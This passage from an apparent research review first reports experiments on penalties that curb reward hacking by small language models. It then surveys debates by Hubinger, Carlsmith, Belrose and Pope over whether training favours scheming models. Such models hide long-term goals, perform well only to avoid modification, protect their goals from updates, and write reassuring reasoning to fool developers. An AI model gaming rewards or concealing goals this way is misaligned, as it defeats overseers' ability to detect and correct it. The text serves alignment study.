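where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the implicit penalty of gradient descent. The argument for it is that if two nearly identical answers receive very different rewards, although their true quality is similar, at least one of the rewards must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the reward is more likely to exploit such errors. To calculate the penalty's effect, the method takes a second gradient at slightly shifted weights, much as sharpness-aware minimisation does. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was negligible next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

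The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. During training, either a fixed rule or a language-model judge rated their answers.

| Regularisation | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
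| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the judge and no regularisation, training almost destroyed the larger model's ability to give correct answers. The KL penalty prevented this, and the gradient penalty worked even better. With the fixed rule, which is harder to fool, the KL penalty lowered accuracy and the gradient penalty raised it by three to four points.

The gradient penalty also did best when a reward model trained on preferences supplied the ratings. Answers from a model with 3 billion weights beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training, so early stopping alone did not match the penalties. However, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the final answers,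 so any bias it has could have affected both.

Another experiment separates the effect of the training path from that of the KL penalty's strength. Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the penalty's reference model to the current model. In theory, two rounds have the same best possible model as training with half the penalty, which would make the trick in the earlier example much more common. Yet on a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a model with a billion weights from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening the penalty did not produce this gain. Within each round, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's errors fell together after the reward had levelled off.

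The researchers attribute this to implicit gradient regularisation. That explanation relies on results for plain gradient descent, but Cattaneo and colleagues derived a penalty of the opposite sign for Adam at common settings. The explicit penalty does not depend on this explanation, but its theoretical justification assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly applies to text. All the trained models were small, with at most 3 billion weights.

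The reward can be wrong even where it is flat. If a judge gives full marks to any answer that claims to have been checked, changing the wording slightly will not lower the score, so the gradient penalty will not discourage the model from exploiting this flaw. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe such a case, but they warn that their method could encourage reward hacking if one arose, and that a small gradient would then be falsely reassuring.

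## Arguments from training biases to hidden goals

In the reward-hacking experiments, developers could find the fault by checking whether the model's answers were correct. Some AI safety researchers worry about a fault that no check of the answers during training would reveal. A scheming (or deceptively aligned) model has a goal of its own that extends beyond training. It does what its developers want because they would change or discard it if it scored poorly, and it acts differently once it can do so safely.

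A model with hidden goals and a model that shares its developers' aims could give exactly the same answers in training. They would then have the same loss, so the loss could not determine which one training produces. The debate is therefore about which model training's inductive biases favor.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that gradient descent will produce the scheming model by default. He assumes that training is varied and difficult enough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of model:

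- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and performs well in training as a means to it.

### Does the order of learning matter?

Hubinger makes his case twice because he thinks researchers understand training biases too poorly to rely on one account of them. One version assumes high path dependence, where the outcome depends on what the model happens to learn first, so similar runs can end with very different models; the other assumes low path dependence, where similar runs converge on the same solution.

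Hubinger finds some evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data can behave very differently on new kinds of sentence, which suggests high path dependence. Grokking suggests low path dependence, because the networks end up with the same exact rule after a long period of poor answers. So does the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD and random sampling favour similar functions. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

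The later bracket experiment found both patterns within one task, so path dependence seems to vary with the architecture and settings.

### The step-by-step argument

For the case of high path dependence, Hubinger asks which model gradient descent can reach by the shortest and steepest route. Early in training, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, in a game where the coin always lies at the right-hand edge, it may learn to move right rather than to get the coin.

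Training corrects such a substitute more slowly as it gets closer to the intended goal. Mark Xu points out in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* that if the two agree in 99% of cases, the benefit of a further correction is 99% smaller. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how training works. Hubinger therefore expects the model to understand what the developers want before its own goals match theirs.

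Gradient descent can then improve the score by connecting the model's behaviour to this understanding. Making the model corrigible requires specifying exactly whose wishes count and how to read them, and every mistake lowers the score. Hubinger argues that making it deceptive only requires turning an existing goal into a long-term one. For example, a model with the goal of getting coins indefinitely has a reason to score well now if it understands training.

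The XOR model of shortcut learning supports the first part of this argument. The right rule eventually overtook the shortcut, but it took much longer when fewer examples conflicted with the shortcut. The argument for scheming also depends on the network working out what training rewards and using that to protect what it has already learned, which the network in the XOR model could not do.

In the comments on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk questions whether making a goal long-term is a small change, because the model must already be able to plan that far ahead and some of its goals may make sense only at a particular point in a task. An aligned goal requires less planning, so it could form earlier. Xu thinks long-term goals are the natural outcome, because "care about apples" is simpler than "care about apples in this episode". But this compares two English phrases and does not show which goal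 requires the smaller change to a network's weights.

### Counting, simplicity and speed

Under low path dependence, the properties of the final model matter more than the route training took to reach it. Hubinger starts with a counting argument that only one goal matches the developers' goal exactly, and a few ways of pointing to it work reliably, but almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming.

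He then compares the simplest model of each kind. Suppose a model consists of knowledge about the world, a method of planning and a goal. All three kinds need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in the goal. An aligned model needs a goal as complicated as the one its developers intended, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available.

Selection for speed disfavours schemers, because they have to work out that performing well serves their goal. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more. He cites an experiment with translation models in which the smallest network that could fit the training data had the worst test loss, and concludes that selecting for speed would make models generalise badly.

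He measures the overall bias towards schemers in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A bias of 10 bits makes a schemer about 1,000 times as likely as an aligned model, and he thinks developers could overcome it fairly easily. A bias of 10,000 bits might require a different way of training. He does not know the actual number. When a commenter asked for probabilities, Hubinger roughly guessed a 30% chance of deceptively aligned language models if language modelling leads to transformative AI first, and an 80% chance of deceptively aligned agents if reinforcement learning in complex environments does.

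### How large are the differences?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two ways a property such as simplicity could affect which goal a model learns. Simplicity could contribute to reward, for instance because a simpler goal leaves more weights free for other tasks. Or it could be an extra criterion, so that SGD favours the simpler of two goals even when both get the same reward.

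He doubts that the number of possible schemers is enough to make scheming likely. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates, a preference against schemers worth 100 steps would cancel those odds, and a large training run may have over a million. But a step helps only if it distinguishes schemers from other models. If their losses are identical, the preference has to come from a criterion other than the loss.

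Carlsmith gives more weight to a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. Many goals could lead a model to scheme and still score well, so without a good reason to expect otherwise, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that the argument is informal.

He also estimates the size of the other two effects for a model with a trillion weights. The first two rows of the table come from his discussion of simplicity and the third from his discussion of speed.

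| Difference | Assumptions | Share of the model's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a concept such as honesty in the goal | 10,000 such concepts take up 1% of the weights | 0.0001% of weights |
| Pointing to a concept the model already has | 2⁵⁰ concepts, one weight per bit | 0.000000005% of weights |
| Reasoning that scheming pays | 10 of 10,000 consecutive steps | 0.1% of computation |

The second row is the more relevant estimate of the simplicity advantage, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward to perform well. On these figures, the schemer's speed disadvantage is much larger than its simplicity advantage. The calculation may overstate the speed disadvantage if the model can store its conclusion or do the reasoning in parallel with other work. Carlsmith adds that incidental choices, such as when training stops, could matter more than either effect.

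These percentages are useful for judging contributions to reward, but misleading if simplicity is an extra criterion. If the probability of a solution halves with each additional bit, as in the kind of selection Carlsmith thinks Hubinger has in mind, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A difference of this size can therefore be negligible or decisive, depending on how SGD selects solutions.

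For a Bayesian learner, the formula from singular learning theory trades off simplicity against loss. As an invented example, suppose a schemer's learning coefficient is 50 lower than a non-schemer's, but its extra reasoning raises the loss by 0.000001 per example. The formula favours the schemer up to about a billion examples. SGD doesn't necessarily favour the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, but to support comparing the two, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple general solution and later a more complex memorising one. A Bayesian learner would prefer these solutions in the same order as data increased.

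A strong preference for simplicity would also make it harder for a schemer to keep its goal. Carlsmith notes that SGD would continue to simplify the goal after the model began to scheme, even if the model performed well. Hubinger himself says that, once a model is scheming, only updates from regularisation still affect its goal. Weight decay is one source of such updates, and among solutions with equal loss, even a weak penalty can determine where the weights drift.

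### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, though trained networks do. For example, adding two four-digit numbers has 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. A training set of 992 questions does not determine the answers to the others, and almost every function that fits the training set gets nearly all of the others wrong.

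Networks can also generalise badly. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers rewarded networks for mistakes on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible solutions cannot be used to predict which one SGD will find, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

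Commenters replied that the overfitting argument wrongly counts every function equally, when simple functions correspond to many more settings of the network's weights than complex ones do. If programs are 20 bits long and a goal takes 5 bits to specify, the other 15 can have any value, so 1 program in 32 has that goal. If the goal takes 15 bits, only 1 in 32,768 does. Counting programs therefore favours simple solutions, which is compatible with good generalisation, but it also favours scheming if a schemer's program needs fewer specified bits.

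This answers the overfitting example, but another commenter pointed out that it makes counting redundant, because the argument now rests entirely on simplicity. The same commenter cited the coin game, where moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent pursue the coin. The reply was that the agent was far too limited to scheme, whereas a capable schemer would pass such a test whatever its goal.

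*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to examine the choice of what to count. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole area inside the circle. "Random goal" is similarly ambiguous until someone specifies the process that generates the goal.

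One commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space. The post's author answered that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, but evolution can still select for legs quite reliably. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less when the count has little connection to how developers train models.

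Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network will have a separate slot that training could fill with one goal or another. They expect it to learn a collection of habits that depend on context, and they treat a goal as a description of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, counting possible goals makes little sense. A model could still behave well in training and badly elsewhere without a hidden plan, as networks that use shortcuts do.

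### Several meanings of "simple"

Even in the two-weight problem, different measures of simplicity favoured different perfect fits. The arguments about scheming use further meanings:

- **Program length** depends on the programming language, and a short program may need a large network to run it.
- **Number of weights used** is the measure that Carlsmith prefers. Hubinger uses the size of a network as a measure of speed, so his translation example could equally count against a preference for few weights.
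- **Low frequency** means that a function's output changes little when its input changes slightly. Belrose and Pope argue that this bias works against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But a cue that looks subtle to people can cause a large change in a network's internal activations.
- **Prior probability** is the measure Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. If "simple" just means "likely", then saying that schemers are likely because they are simple is circular.

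Biases can also change with the data. Hubinger's example of inductive bias is a network that learns to sort images by colour when shape would work as well. In the comments, Alex Turner attributes similar preferences to random cropping, which often removes an object's shape but leaves its texture. He says networks learn shapes when the crops keep more of the image.

### From weights to goals

Norm and sharpness describe weights, and results about early learning describe features or functions. To apply these findings to goals, researchers would need a way to identify a model's goal without relying on its behaviour in training, as well as pairs of models with the same training loss but different goals. They could then compare the models' norms and sharpness, using measures that don't change when the weights are rescaled, and test whether further training turns a model with one goal into a model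 with the other.

Research on emergent misalignment has made part of this comparison, between learning to give bad advice in general and learning to give it only in a narrow domain. It found the general solution more efficient and more stable. But that misbehaviour shows up in answers to ordinary questions, whereas a schemer would try to hide its goal.

Without such a comparison, we cannot tell whether weight decay would favour schemers. A schemer might need less weight norm for a simpler goal but more for its additional reasoning. In the bracket experiment, weight decay favoured different rules at different depths, so it may favour schemers in some models and disfavour them in others.

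Weight decay has a clearer effect on parts of a network that training leaves unused. In the one-layer bracket models, it removed a leftover circuit that affected only unfamiliar strings. It might similarly remove a harmful response that is never active in training. A schemer's goal would be harder to remove, because it helps produce the good performance that training rewards.

Weight decay would also shrink unused weights slowly. With a learning rate of η = 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, 40 steps of fine-tuning would shrink an unused weight by only 0.04%.

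The learning rate might matter if a model tried to protect its goal. Xu suggests that the model could make many of its calculations depend on the goal's exact form, so that any change to the goal would badly damage performance. The loss would then probably curve sharply in the directions that alter the goal. A high learning rate makes such solutions unstable, though this instability would not necessarily lead to a better goal.

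To act on speed more directly, Carlsmith suggests that developers limit a model's computation, put it under time pressure, or make it plan in writing that people can read. Hubinger thinks rewarding short written reasoning might discourage scheming on easy inputs, but not on those that need long reasoning anyway. He also warns that a schemer could write whatever would reassure its developers.

Carlsmith notes that longer training may give SGD's biases more time to act, as in the second fall in test error during double descent. If so, stopping early would make the result depend more on the order in which the model learns things. Ending training before the model understood its situation would prevent scheming, but the model would also lack abilities that depend on this understanding. Language models also learn a good deal about how training works just by predicting text about machine learning.

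None of these writers bases the case on an experiment that varied weight decay or stopping time and measured the effect on scheming. Early stopping did prevent some emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, but the researchers could test each checkpoint for the unwanted behaviour, which a scheming model would try to hide. Hubinger expects that giving models staged opportunities to misbehave would expose some early schemers, but that retraining those models could make them more cautious. He would rather have developers inspect a model's internal workings early in training, before it has a reason to hide anything.
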